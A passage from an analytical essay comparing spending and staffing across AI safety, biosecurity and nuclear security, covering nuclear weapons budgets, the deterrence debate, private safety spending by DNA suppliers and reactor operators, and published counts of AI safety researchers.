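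The low end of the range therefore looks more realistic for the United States, though other countries' spending would raise the total. Counting all $752 million is also generous, because $590 million of it is NIH research that may take many years to produce anything useful. The AI total would need a discount too, because much of it pays for work that might do little in the worst case, such as filters against everyday misuse.

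### Money for biological risks from AI

AI models that could help someone design a pathogen have drawn new money into both AI safety and biosecurity. To avoid counting it twice, an analyst can classify each grant by the work it pays for. Testing or restricting AI models counts as AI safety, even if the danger is biological. Detecting, preventing or treating disease counts as biosecurity, even if the researchers use AI or fear that AI will create the disease. If a grant pays for both and the budget doesn't separate them, the analyst should count half toward each field.

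Under this rule, the US center's tests of whether models help with biological weapons count as AI safety, as does the Hewlett Foundation's grant for research on AI benchmarks. BARDA's use of AI to find new drugs and SecureBio's pathogen detection count as biosecurity, but SecureBio's testing of AI models counts as AI safety.

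## How much of government nuclear spending counts

The nine countries with nuclear weapons spent $118.8 billion on them in 2025. Governments probably spend a few billion dollars on everything else related to nuclear risk. Whether nuclear security looks well funded therefore depends mainly on whether weapons spending counts as spending to prevent their use. The problem is milder for biodefense, because only a small part of its research could cause a pandemic.

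### What the budgets pay for

*Premeditated* (2026), an annual count of nuclear weapons spending by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), puts US spending at $69.2 billion, more than that of the other eight nuclear-armed countries combined. China spent $13.5 billion, the UK $12.6 billion and Russia $9.5 billion. The Chinese figure is little more than a guess, because ICAN assumes that China spends 4% of its military budget on nuclear weapons. That share comes from estimates made in 2011 and 2020, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2020. If the share has doubled too, the world total is about $132 billion.

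These sums pay for warheads and for the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry them. The US Congress provided $788 million for one new cruise missile, the Long-Range Standoff Weapon, in fiscal 2026, and the 2027 request would raise that to $1.5 billion, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Arms Control Today's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* puts the program's total procurement cost at $11.8 billion, up from $9.8 billion two years ago. Higher spending doesn't always buy more weapons. ICAN cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that cost overruns on the new Sentinel missile added $24 billion to earlier estimates.

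The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) makes the country's nuclear warheads and runs most of its nonproliferation programs. The table combines figures from NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, which covers Cooperative Threat Reduction, a program that helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. The 2026 figure for warheads includes $3.9 billion that Congress provided separately.

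| US program | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads and the plants that make them | $19,293 million | $24,263 million | $27,441 million |
| Part of that for guarding sites and moving weapons | $1,438 million | $1,694 million | $1,893 million |
| Securing and removing nuclear material | $820 million | $853 million | $656 million |
| Nonproliferation and arms control | $227 million | $212 million | $214 million |
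| Nonproliferation research | $778 million | $809 million | $819 million |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | $531 million | $531 million | $686 million |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | – | $283 million | $221 million |

The 2027 budget request would cut NNSA's nonproliferation programs by 10%. Funding for securing and removing nuclear material would fall by 23%. NNSA's total nonproliferation budget would still be 1% higher than in 2026, because it also covers counterterrorism and incident response, which would get 29% more. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists the proposed cuts to nonproliferation money and staff among the issues that members of Congress have raised.

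### Whether each program lowers the risk

Guarding warheads and moving them securely makes theft and accidents less likely. In 1961, two nuclear bombs fell from a plane over North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed, according to 80,000 Hours. During a crisis, a government might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. But a country would guard its warheads even if it had no interest in preventing war, much as AI companies would protect their models from thieves whether or not they cared about safety.

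Command and control covers the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders would use to detect an attack and order a response. Better systems could prevent an accidental war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. But the same systems would also help a country fight a nuclear war. Some also serve conventional forces, so an attack on them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. Their cost is spread across many military programs, so an analyst can't easily separate it from spending on weapons.

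Nonproliferation lowers the chance of nuclear war indirectly, by limiting the number of states that could fight one. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that could in principle go to war, and a tenth state would make it 45. Securing uranium and plutonium also keeps terrorists from building a bomb. But none of this shrinks the arsenals that could cause the largest wars. If a terrorist bomb killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, the bomb would have to be 10,000 times as likely as the war for the expected deaths to be equal.

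NNSA's nonproliferation work also has commercial aims, including promoting American industry and expanding nuclear power (NNSA 2025). In its 2027 request, NNSA calls the commercial nuclear industry a "force multiplier" for the nonproliferation budget. An analyst who discounts the US AI testing center for promoting American industry should discount this work for the same reason.

Cooperative Threat Reduction can make war less likely by keeping weapons and materials from spreading, and less damaging by destroying weapons. But the program now also covers biological and chemical threats, and its budget isn't split by type of threat. If half the money goes to those other threats, only $141 million counts as nuclear spending, and some of the rest may already be in the broad total for US biodefense. The program is part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so adding its budget to the agency's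 roughly $1 billion would count it twice.

The main international bodies have small budgets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, spends around €200 million on safety, security and verification, much of it on power plant safety. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban has a budget of about $125 million. Test bans make it harder to develop new warheads but don't remove existing ones. 80,000 Hours lists both figures without giving a year, so they may be out of date.

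Arms control staff can make war less likely and less damaging if they negotiate limits that countries keep, but published estimates of their cost differ widely. 80,000 Hours puts the State Department's arms control bureau at about $8 million a year, while another published figure, for 2013, is $31.2 million. The department has since merged the bureau with its nonproliferation bureau, a change DiNanno (2026) called "long overdue" in Senate testimony. The merger will make arms control spending even harder to isolate.

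### Whether deterrence counts

The argument for counting weapons spending is that it makes nuclear war less likely. On this view, no government will launch a nuclear attack if it expects to be destroyed in return. The threat of retaliation is believable only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack. Because weapons age and rivals keep improving theirs, a country has to spend money every year to keep the threat believable. NNSA (2026) made a version of this argument to the Senate in April, when it said that the United States faces "two near-peer nuclear adversaries" for the first time.

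Fear of retaliation probably makes attacks less likely. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although luck also played a part. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo, and an officer who happened to be on board refused to authorize it. The need for weapons that would survive an attack is a good reason to pay for submarines, which are hard to find, but a much weaker reason to pay for a large arsenal. 80,000 Hours found claims that hundreds of warheads are enough for minimal deterrence, but couldn't find the source of that number.

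Even if deterrence works, some weapons spending may have another purpose. The political scientist Jeffrey Lewis told 80,000 Hours that competition between the Navy, Army and Air Force affects US military spending far more than broad strategy does. If that is true of nuclear weapons, part of their budget is not meant for deterrence and should not count as spending on nuclear security.

ICAN makes the opposite case. Nuclear war is possible only because the weapons exist, and each country's arsenal helps create the threats that other countries use to justify theirs. Deterrence has to work every year, and people and machines sometimes fail. In a podcast summary, 80,000 Hours notes that even a 1 in 500 chance of nuclear war each year adds up to about 18% over a century (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). If deterrence fails, larger arsenals can kill more people.

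Nuclear war requires nuclear weapons, but that is an argument about all nine arsenals together. If one country disarmed alone, it would remove only its own part of the danger and might encourage a rival to threaten it. ICAN, though, campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. There is some evidence that countries arm in response to one another, since prominent American experts want to double the number of deployed US warheads in response to China's buildup. But countries also have reasons to arm that don't depend on what their rivals build.

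Both cases could be partly right, because one is mainly about the chance of war and the other is also about the damage it would do. Suppose that nuclear arsenals reduce the chance of a major war from 1% a year to 0.2%, but raise the number of deaths in such a war from 50 million to 500 million. Expected deaths would then double, from 500,000 a year to a million. With other equally plausible numbers, they would fall.

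A middle position is to judge each system separately. Submarines that would survive an attack reduce the pressure to fire first. A missile that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead may raise the risk, because an enemy can't tell which warhead it carries. For this reason, 80,000 Hours described the US decision not to develop a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile as a possible success. NNSA's 2027 plans now include a warhead for that missile. Counting all weapons spending as work on preventing nuclear war would make this reversal look like an increase in that work.

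NNSA also calls several new Russian weapons "destabilizing", so it accepts that some weapons, at least Russian ones, raise the risk. Some of the most important effects on risk come from spending outside nuclear budgets. In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, US stealth bombers carrying about $6 billion worth of conventional missiles strike around 2,000 targets. If those targets included missile launchers, an enemy might fear losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike and use them early.

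It is better to leave weapons spending out of the main total and report it separately than to use weighted effort, which would give spending that raises the risk a negative weight. The weighted result would depend almost entirely on guesswork, because nobody can estimate precisely enough how much of the spending lowers the risk and how much raises it. If 51% of the $118.8 billion lowered the risk and 49% raised it by the same amount per dollar, the net contribution would be $2.4 billion, but with the shares reversed it would be minus $2.4 billion.

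### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours range

80,000 Hours tried to account for this problem in its older estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year by discounting government spending. Christian Ruhl, who has studied nuclear risk for Founders Pledge, objected that the range still seemed to include many loosely related programs, such as reactor safety, the security of nuclear material and probably some weapons maintenance. Ruhl compared this to adding up spending on AI ethics and AI capabilities and concluding that AI safety isn't neglected.

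Ruhl also pointed out that labels can mislead. The largest grant listed under "nuclear issues" in a database of peace and security funding came from a US government agency and paid for storing spent nuclear fuel in Maryland. Ruhl suggested instead adding up spending by the relevant parts of the State Department, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a few other offices, and expected a much lower total.

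One critic replied that most of these programs do help prevent nuclear war, because more nuclear states make war more likely, nobody can build a bomb without nuclear material, and a faulty weapon or warning system could cause an accident. The critic also said that 80,000 Hours had already lowered the range to account for how useful the spending was. Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours had given no source for the range. This critic thought a similar estimate for AI could also reach billions of dollars if it included the cost of regulating technology.

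Ruhl's comparison with AI capabilities works well for weapons but less well for nonproliferation. Keeping plutonium away from terrorists is more like keeping an AI model away from criminals, which many people would count as AI safety. His objection is also stronger against the top of the range than the bottom. The budgets that 80,000 Hours lists total less than $4 billion when weapons spending is excluded, and his objection mostly doesn't apply to its current estimate of $1 billion.

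### Totals under three matching rules

Comparing the two fields requires an AI equivalent for each kind of nuclear spending. Arms control and war prevention correspond to alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and direct work on AI risk by donors and governments. Nonproliferation corresponds to protecting models from theft and misuse. Building weapons for deterrence corresponds to building powerful AI to keep a less careful rival from getting ahead, a reason some AI companies give for their work.

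The table uses 2026 figures where possible. For AI, it again uses an assumed cost of $1.5 million per company employee.

| What counts | Nuclear security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and war prevention | $0.4 billion | $1.7–2.2 billion |
| That plus nonproliferation and material security | $2.6 billion | $2.2–2.7 billion |
| Everything meant to prevent use | $122 billion | At least $50 billion |

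The $0.4 billion figure consists of $212 million for NNSA's arms control line, $31 million for the State Department's bureau, $125 million for the test-ban organization, $10 million for the UN's disarmament office and $30 million from donors. It is probably too high, because NNSA's line also covers nonproliferation and the UN office also deals with other weapons. The $2.6 billion figure adds NNSA's other nonproliferation programs, Cooperative Threat Reduction and about $220 million for the IAEA. The $122 billion figure adds counterterrorism and the world's spending on nuclear weapons.

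If only arms control and war prevention count, AI safety gets four to five times as much money as nuclear security. With nonproliferation included on both sides, the two fields get about the same. Counting everything makes nuclear security look much better funded, but the AI figure in that row is only the illustrative $50 billion for the leading companies' computing power, and their full spending on AI could be much higher. The purpose test is also harder to apply to AI companies, because they build models to sell them, whereas governments say nuclear weapons are for deterrence.

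The two smaller nuclear totals leave out other governments' national programs. If those programs together cost as much as the American ones, the narrowest total would be about $0.7 billion, still well below AI safety's, and the total with nonproliferation would be $4.8 billion, roughly twice AI safety's. Adding the $1.7 billion for guarding and moving American warheads, instead of other governments' programs, would bring the second total to $4.3 billion, also more than AI safety gets. So if nonproliferation counts, either field could easily have more funding.

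These totals count every dollar in full, however useful the spending is. To get from $2.6 billion to 80,000 Hours' figure of $1 billion, an analyst would have to count each additional dollar for nonproliferation and material security as 27 cents. That seems reasonable for someone worried about wars between the existing nuclear powers, but too low for someone who thinks a new nuclear state is the most likely cause of a war.

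A large government budget can also give donors better opportunities. If public spending does little to reduce the risk but outsiders can influence how the money is spent, a small advocacy group may achieve a lot by redirecting some of it. NNSA is seeking $7.1 billion more for weapons in 2027 than its regular 2026 budget provided. Redirecting 1% of that increase to war prevention would move $71 million, more than twice what donors spend on nuclear risk in a year. In that case, more government spending would make the next donated dollar more valuable, although neglectedness scores are based on the opposite assumption.

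### Why dollars fit diplomacy poorly

Diplomacy depends less on money than on trust, timing and political support. Much of it is also hard to find in a budget. A diplomat who calms a crisis between India and Pakistan may work at an embassy that also handles trade and visas. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* reports that the administration's 2027 request for diplomacy, foreign aid and related programs was 29% below the 2026 level, which implies a 2026 budget of about $50 billion. If only 1% of that helped prevent nuclear war, counting it would add $500 million to the narrowest total, more than doubling it.

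New START is an example of a cheap agreement with potentially large effects. Until it expired in February 2026, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, meaning warheads on missiles or bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that without the treaty the two countries could roughly double their deployed warheads within months by loading stored ones onto existing missiles. That would add about 3,100 deployed warheads between them. The State Department's arms control bureau had a budget of about $31 million in 2013, so the proposed increase for weapons in 2027 could pay for a bureau of that size for more than 200 years.

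However, we can't give New START credit for every warhead the two countries left in storage. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and either country might have stayed near the limits anyway to save money or avoid a race. The treaty also didn't prevent a broader buildup while it lasted. According to *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'* (2026), nuclear-armed countries were already moving more warheads from storage onto delivery systems in 2025. Still, the treaty's end would barely show up in a count of dollars, even if it proves to be the most important change in nuclear risk this year.

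The Nunn-Lugar program, the original form of Cooperative Threat Reduction, combined funding with diplomacy. Congress created it in 1991 to secure and eliminate nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. It paid for measurable work, such as destroying missiles and improving security at storage sites. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

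Spending on Cooperative Threat Reduction is a better guide to the amount of work done, but it still reveals little about the value of another dollar. The program needed permission from governments that were short of money and willing to cooperate. After Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, the United States could not buy the same work there at any price. The Department of War requested 22% less for the program in 2027 than it received in 2026. How serious this cut would be depends on which projects it would cancel and whether other countries would have agreed to them.

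An alternative is to estimate the value of diplomacy directly, as *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* does for advocacy aimed at limiting arsenals. It accounts for the chance that countries will later abandon an agreement, using the rate at which the United States and Russia have abandoned past nuclear treaties. It finds that such advocacy would remain more cost-effective than the charities GiveWell recommends even if the estimated chance of progress were a thousand times lower. But the cost of a campaign and the time it would need are also very uncertain. The result also depends heavily on how many lives a nuclear war would take, so a high estimate doesn't show that the next campaign is likely to succeed.

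## What companies spend on pandemic and nuclear safety

The $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion for AI safety includes an estimated $533 million that AI companies spend on their own safety teams, but the totals for biosecurity and nuclear security include no company spending. A fair comparison has to either add what drug makers, DNA manufacturers and reactor operators spend for similar purposes or leave out the $533 million.

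### Vaccines and drugs without a guaranteed market

A company that develops a vaccine against a possible future pandemic may never sell any of it. IFPMA, the drug industry's international trade association, reports in *Strengthening global health security* (2026) that a vaccine can take 10 to 15 years and over $1 billion to develop. Only about 10% of the products that enter human trials reach the market. The association wants governments to offer more subsidies and purchase guarantees, so it has a reason to stress these risks.

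Still, companies behave as if the risks are real. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) names three antivirals, including remdesivir, that dropped out of development as outbreaks waned or companies changed strategy. IFPMA cites an industry finding that none of the 13 virus families with pandemic potential has enough antivirals in development. For seven of them, the pipeline is critically weak or empty.

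The cost of one vaccine gives a rough idea of what companies spend. A vaccine that takes $1 billion and 10 to 15 years to develop costs $67 million to $100 million a year. If companies were funding between one and ten such projects with their own money, they would be spending between $67 million and $1 billion a year. The number of projects is a guess, but the true figure is probably nearer the bottom of this range because few projects are in development. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* puts all funding for global health research at just over $8 billion in 2024, but that includes research unrelated to pandemics and money that doesn't come from companies.

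Payments from BARDA and other agencies don't belong in this estimate because the government totals already include them. Much of the private money also depends on government promises to buy the products. During COVID-19, advance purchase agreements made manufacturers confident enough to expand their factories before regulators had approved the vaccines. When mpox spread, governments were slower to place firm orders, and manufacturers had trouble planning production.

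### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies, and a skilled person could use some of it to build a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore check each order against the sequences of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. These checks bring in little revenue and directly address a catastrophic risk, so nearly all the spending on them passes the purpose test.

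*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) puts the US market for synthetic DNA at $1.6 billion in 2024, or 55% of the world market, which implies worldwide sales of about $2.9 billion. It also says that screening is a relatively small part of operating costs for companies that make specialized DNA. If screening takes 1% to 5% of sales across the industry, a range assumed here for illustration, suppliers spend $29 million to $145 million a year on it.

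RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It estimates that a proposed EU law requiring screening would cost suppliers an average of €270 million a year, with a plausible range of €30 million to €870 million. This is added cost rather than current spending, and it includes legal and administrative work that the law would create. RAND assumes that checking the customer behind a suspicious order costs €100, though some companies report paying only $20.

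Nobody knows how many orders go unscreened. RAND cites a map of 1,000 suppliers, of which only 69 are confirmed to screen orders. But the five largest suppliers have almost half the market, and all of them belong to an industry consortium that requires screening. The consortium has long claimed that its members have 80% of the market, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative used that figure to estimate that one order in five is not screened. RAND traces the 80% to a 2009 statement that nobody has verified.

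### Masks, clean air and start-ups

An estimate of private spending on pandemic safety should count only the extra cost of preparing for a severe pandemic, such as keeping spare production lines or designing a mask that workers could reuse for months. Total sales of masks and air filters would be a poor measure, because hospitals and factories buy them for everyday hazards. The extra cost is too hard to separate from ordinary business spending to estimate even to within an order of magnitude.

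Spending by biosecurity start-ups is also hard to count. Some are funded by government contracts or donations, which the other totals already include. Others sell screening software to DNA suppliers, so adding their budgets to the suppliers' screening costs would count the same money twice. Only money from private investors would add to the total, and 100 start-ups would each have to spend $10 million of it a year to add $1 billion. Researchers who want to sell new screening tools told Hovde and colleagues that uncertainty about future rules makes it harder to raise money.

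### Safety at nuclear power plants

Reactor operators spend far more on safety than DNA suppliers do, though few of the available figures separate safety from other costs.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 2024 | $113 million a year |
| Regulatory paperwork at US plants | About $500 million a year |
| Guards at US plants | About $800 million a year |
| All maintenance and upgrades at US plants | About $8 billion a year |
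| US upgrades after Fukushima | Over $4 billion in total |
| Upgrades after Fukushima in nine countries | Over $40 billion in total |

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and spread good practice. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* show that contributions made up 95% of its revenue in 2024. Its executives' pay alone was $19.3 million, almost two thirds of what donors worldwide spend on reducing nuclear risk.

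The paperwork figure is the $8.6 million per plant from American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context*, multiplied by about 60 plants. The figure for guards is only an illustration, which assumes 150 guards at each of 54 plants and a full cost of $100,000 per guard.

The $8 billion figure in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* includes a lot of work that only keeps the plants running. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Costs in Context* shows that capital spending at US plants fell from $11.1 billion in 2012 to $5.4 billion in 2023, partly because operators had finished their safety upgrades. Some of the earlier spending went to extending the plants' lives and raising their output.

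After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami disabled the plant's backup power, regulators required operators to prepare for similar emergencies. American companies spent over $4 billion on extra backup equipment and other measures, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*. S&P Global reports a review of nine countries with 289 reactors, which found a total cost of $40 billion and a median of $46.9 million per reactor. The total implies an average of $138 million per reactor, so some countries must have spent much more per reactor than others. Spread over nine years, the total was about $4.4 billion a year, but most of that work should now be complete.

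The institute, the paperwork and the guards together cost about $1.4 billion a year in the United States. Adding all $8 billion of maintenance and upgrades gives an upper limit of $9.4 billion. The United States has a little over a fifth of the world's reactors, so if reactors elsewhere cost as much to keep safe, the world total is roughly $6 billion to $40 billion a year.

### Why reactor safety has little bearing on nuclear war

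Almost none of the money companies spend on nuclear safety makes nuclear war less likely. A power reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb, because its uranium isn't enriched enough. A meltdown can drive people from their homes for years, but it doesn't give any government a reason to launch missiles. Backup generators at a power plant, for example, do nothing to prevent false alarms like the Soviet one in 1983.

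Guards at a power plant protect it mainly against sabotage. Thieves who stole fresh fuel would still have to enrich it to make a bomb, and spent fuel is dangerously radioactive and needs complex chemical processing. Safer reactors could slightly reduce the harm if a power plant were attacked during a war, but this would matter little if hundreds of warheads had exploded.

Companies that enrich uranium are the main exception, because the machines they use can also make material for weapons. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program. Better security at that company might have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Only a handful of companies enrich uranium commercially, so they probably spend little on security compared with the $2.6 billion spent on nuclear security when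 nonproliferation is included.

### Why companies spend the money

Reactor operators have little choice about spending on safety, because they can't run a plant without a license and an accident can ruin them. By January 2014, the owner of the Fukushima plant expected to pay more than ¥5 trillion (about $50 billion) in compensation, according to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). But regulators don't require every safety upgrade. EcoWatch's *Fukushima Should Have Served as Wake-Up Call for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) reports critics' complaints that the American regulator rejected useful upgrades under a rule that compares their costs and benefits.

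Vaccine makers work on pandemic products mostly when a government funds the work or promises to buy the products. AI companies spend on safety largely by choice, because customers want reliable products, and because of newer laws.

DNA suppliers are the closest parallel to the AI companies. They began screening orders voluntarily, partly because they feared lawsuits and a scandal that would damage the whole industry. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy, taking full effect in October 2027, that will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers will still have little reason to pay for screening. Major American suppliers want a law that covers everyone, which would stop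 competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

Voluntary safety work is uneven in AI as well. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse, but that only 3% of specialized AI tools for biological design had any safeguards in 2025.

Fear of liability also gives companies less reason to prevent pandemics than reactor accidents. IFPMA puts the economic loss from COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion or more, almost 5,000 times the yearly sales of the whole DNA synthesis industry. A supplier that caused such a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage, so it has no financial reason to spend as much on prevention as the public would want. The same is true of an AI company that caused a global catastrophe.

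RAND estimates that mandatory screening in the EU would yield roughly €6 in benefits for every €1 it cost, mostly for people who neither buy nor sell DNA. Hovde and colleagues cite a British estimate of £3.50 per £1. The two estimates aren't independent, because RAND adapted the British model, and both depend on guesses about how likely an engineered pandemic is. But if they are even roughly right, companies left to themselves spend too little on screening.

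### Whether making one's own product safe counts

AI companies create much of the risk that their safety teams work on. DNA suppliers create a smaller part of the risk they try to prevent, because the DNA they sell is harmless until someone misuses it, and natural pandemics arise without it. In RAND's model, even mandatory screening in the EU would stop only 35% of attacks, mostly because attackers could order from abroad. Vaccine makers usually didn't cause the diseases they work on. Reactor operators create the risk of accidents, but companies don't decide whether to start a nuclear war.

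One view is that a company that reduces a danger from its own product is only paying a cost of doing business. A factory with a filter on its chimney still makes the air dirtier than it would be without the factory. If such spending counted as safety work, an AI company that doubled both its most dangerous work and its safety team would make AI safety look less neglected, even though the danger had grown.

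This is a good argument against giving the company moral credit, but neglectedness measures the resources already going to a problem, whoever provides them. A donor who wants to fund research on deceptive models needs to know what Anthropic's staff have already tried. The extra danger from a larger AI industry belongs under the scale of the problem, so also deducting it from the resources would count it twice.

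A company's spending on the safety of its own product should count if it is aimed at the catastrophe in question, and otherwise be treated as a cost of business. Under this rule, research on deceptive AI models and screening of DNA orders count, but content moderation and routine tests for a vaccine's side effects don't. Reactor safety doesn't count toward preventing nuclear war, though it would count in a study of nuclear accidents. An analyst who weights effort could also count published research and free screening software, which help other companies, more heavily than a filter that works on only one company's model.

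The table shows how much company money each counting rule would add per year.

| Company spending counted | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on companies' own products | Under $100 million | $0.1–1.0 billion | Close to zero |
| Own products, if aimed at the catastrophe | $533 million | $0.1–1.1 billion | Small, no reliable figure |
| Everything that companies call safety | $2.5 billion | No reliable figure | $6–40 billion |

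The first figure for AI covers the companies' joint safety fund, Nvidia's donated compute and, at most, all of the Alignment Project. The biosecurity figures cover only vaccines, drugs and DNA screening.

If safety work on companies' own products counts when it is aimed at preventing the catastrophe, the strict total for biosecurity rises from $2.3 billion to between $2.4 billion and $3.4 billion. AI safety gets $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion, so the two fields are still close, with biosecurity probably somewhat ahead. If work on companies' own products doesn't count, AI safety falls to between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion, while biosecurity gets $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion, or 1.1 to 2.3 times as much. The total for nuclear security hardly changes, because companies spend almost nothing on it under either rule.

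## Counting people instead of dollars

Under the middle estimate, one member of an AI company's safety team costs $1.5 million. If an arms control official costs $200,000 a year, the same money would pay for seven. Counting people removes this difference in cost per person, and 80,000 Hours' formula works with either people or dollars.

### When people are the better measure

Headcount is the better measure when a field is short of people rather than money. Coefficient Giving says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a post by a community organizer, says biosecurity is limited mainly by a lack of people.

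Suppose a field spends $300 million a year and employs 1,000 people. Donors double its budget, but it can find only 200 more qualified workers. Its staff grows by 20%, while average spending per person rises from $300,000 to $500,000. Something like this may be happening in AI safety, because Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power.

A headcount also includes much work that is missing from grant databases, because universities pay many of the professors and students who do safety research, and volunteers are unpaid.

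But a headcount leaves out masks, vaccines and computer chips. It counts a new graduate the same as the only person who can supervise ten graduates. It also omits AI agents, which OpenAI's researchers now use heavily. If safety researchers do the same, the number of people increasingly understates how much AI safety work gets done.

The best measure also depends on whether someone is contributing work or money. A person choosing a career adds one worker, so the number of existing workers matters most. A donor adds money, which may not fund more workers.

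### Counts of AI safety workers

Published counts of people in AI safety have grown at least tenfold since 2017, but they don't all count the same people.

| Year | Estimate | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | People working directly on controlling advanced AI |
| 2022 | 300 | Full-time equivalents working directly on existential risk from AI |
| 2023 | 400 | The same group, with a better method |
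| 2025 | 1,100 | Full-time equivalents at AI safety organizations |
| 2026 | Around 1,000 | People working on alignment and control |
| 2026 | A few thousand | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI |

The 2017 figure comes from Wiblin. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* now says that "a few dozen" people worked full-time on these risks that year and that the field grew by 3,000% to reach over a thousand in 2025. That growth rate implies that the field started with about 35 people.

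Hilton got the figure of 300 by going through a database of organizations and judging what share of each one's staff worked directly on existential risk. The 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to 1,500. The rise to 400 was a correction, not growth. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, combined three estimates:

| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy |
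|---|---|---|
| Database of organizations | 196 | 151 |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's earlier count, adapted | 267 | 81 |

The geometric means are about 312 and 107, or 419 in total, which Hilton rounded to 400. The new interval was 200 to 1,000. Hilton excluded people still training for the field, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose. A separate, very uncertain estimate put another 800 people in complementary roles, and including them would have tripled the total.

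The 2025 figure comes from McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists organizations and estimates the staff of each, for a total of about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organizations, then looked at their websites, staff profiles and publications. In comments on a revised version of the analysis, McAleese calls the final staff numbers an "intuitive guess".

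Some of the guesses are too high. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese listed with 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Other guesses are probably too low. The original list has 110 safety staff at four AI companies, less than a third of the 373 that Olson later counted at a slightly different set of companies. An academic also pointed out, and McAleese agreed, that the list counted only people at AI safety organizations and so missed researchers who work on safety without using that label.

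The analysis is less useful as a history of the field. It assumes every organization has had its present staff since it began, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Farquhar found only three or four there at the end of 2016. This assumption makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. McAleese reports growth of 21% a year in technical staff, but going from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 would take about 40% a year. The 40% figure somewhat overstates growth, because the 2025 list covers more organizations.

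### Why 1,000 and a few thousand can both be right

The two figures from 2026 seem to conflict, though both come from 80,000 Hours. In its guide to pressing problems, 80,000 Hours says around 1,000 people do research on alignment and control. According to a footnote, this is based on McAleese's figure of 1,100. It is probably too high for alignment and control research, since about 500 of the 1,100 do non-technical work.

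The larger figure, from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, covers more risks, including the use of AI to seize power or make biological weapons. It also allows for people at organizations that don't call themselves AI safety groups, whom McAleese's count leaves out.

The missing organizations probably explain more of the gap than the extra risks do. The guide says only tens of people work directly on keeping AI from concentrating power, so problems of that kind can't account for thousands of workers. Replying to a reader, Todd was "pretty confident", based on knowing the organizations in the field, that thousands of people but not tens of thousands work on misalignment alone. 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from an expert forecaster but had not published them when Todd replied, so "a few thousand" is an informed guess that outsiders can't check.

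Even a good count wouldn't show whether the field has enough people. A reader asked Hilton whether the 400 should grow to 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered that the minimum might be a few thousand, judging by past technical projects. But McAleese gave two extreme cases, Newton working alone on gravity and about 400,000 people working on the Apollo program, so the answer depends heavily on which projects seem comparable.

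### Biosecurity

According to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, about 160 people work full-time on preventing engineered pandemics or mirror bacteria from threatening humanity's survival. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. This rough tally excludes people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and people whose work helps but isn't aimed at the worst cases.

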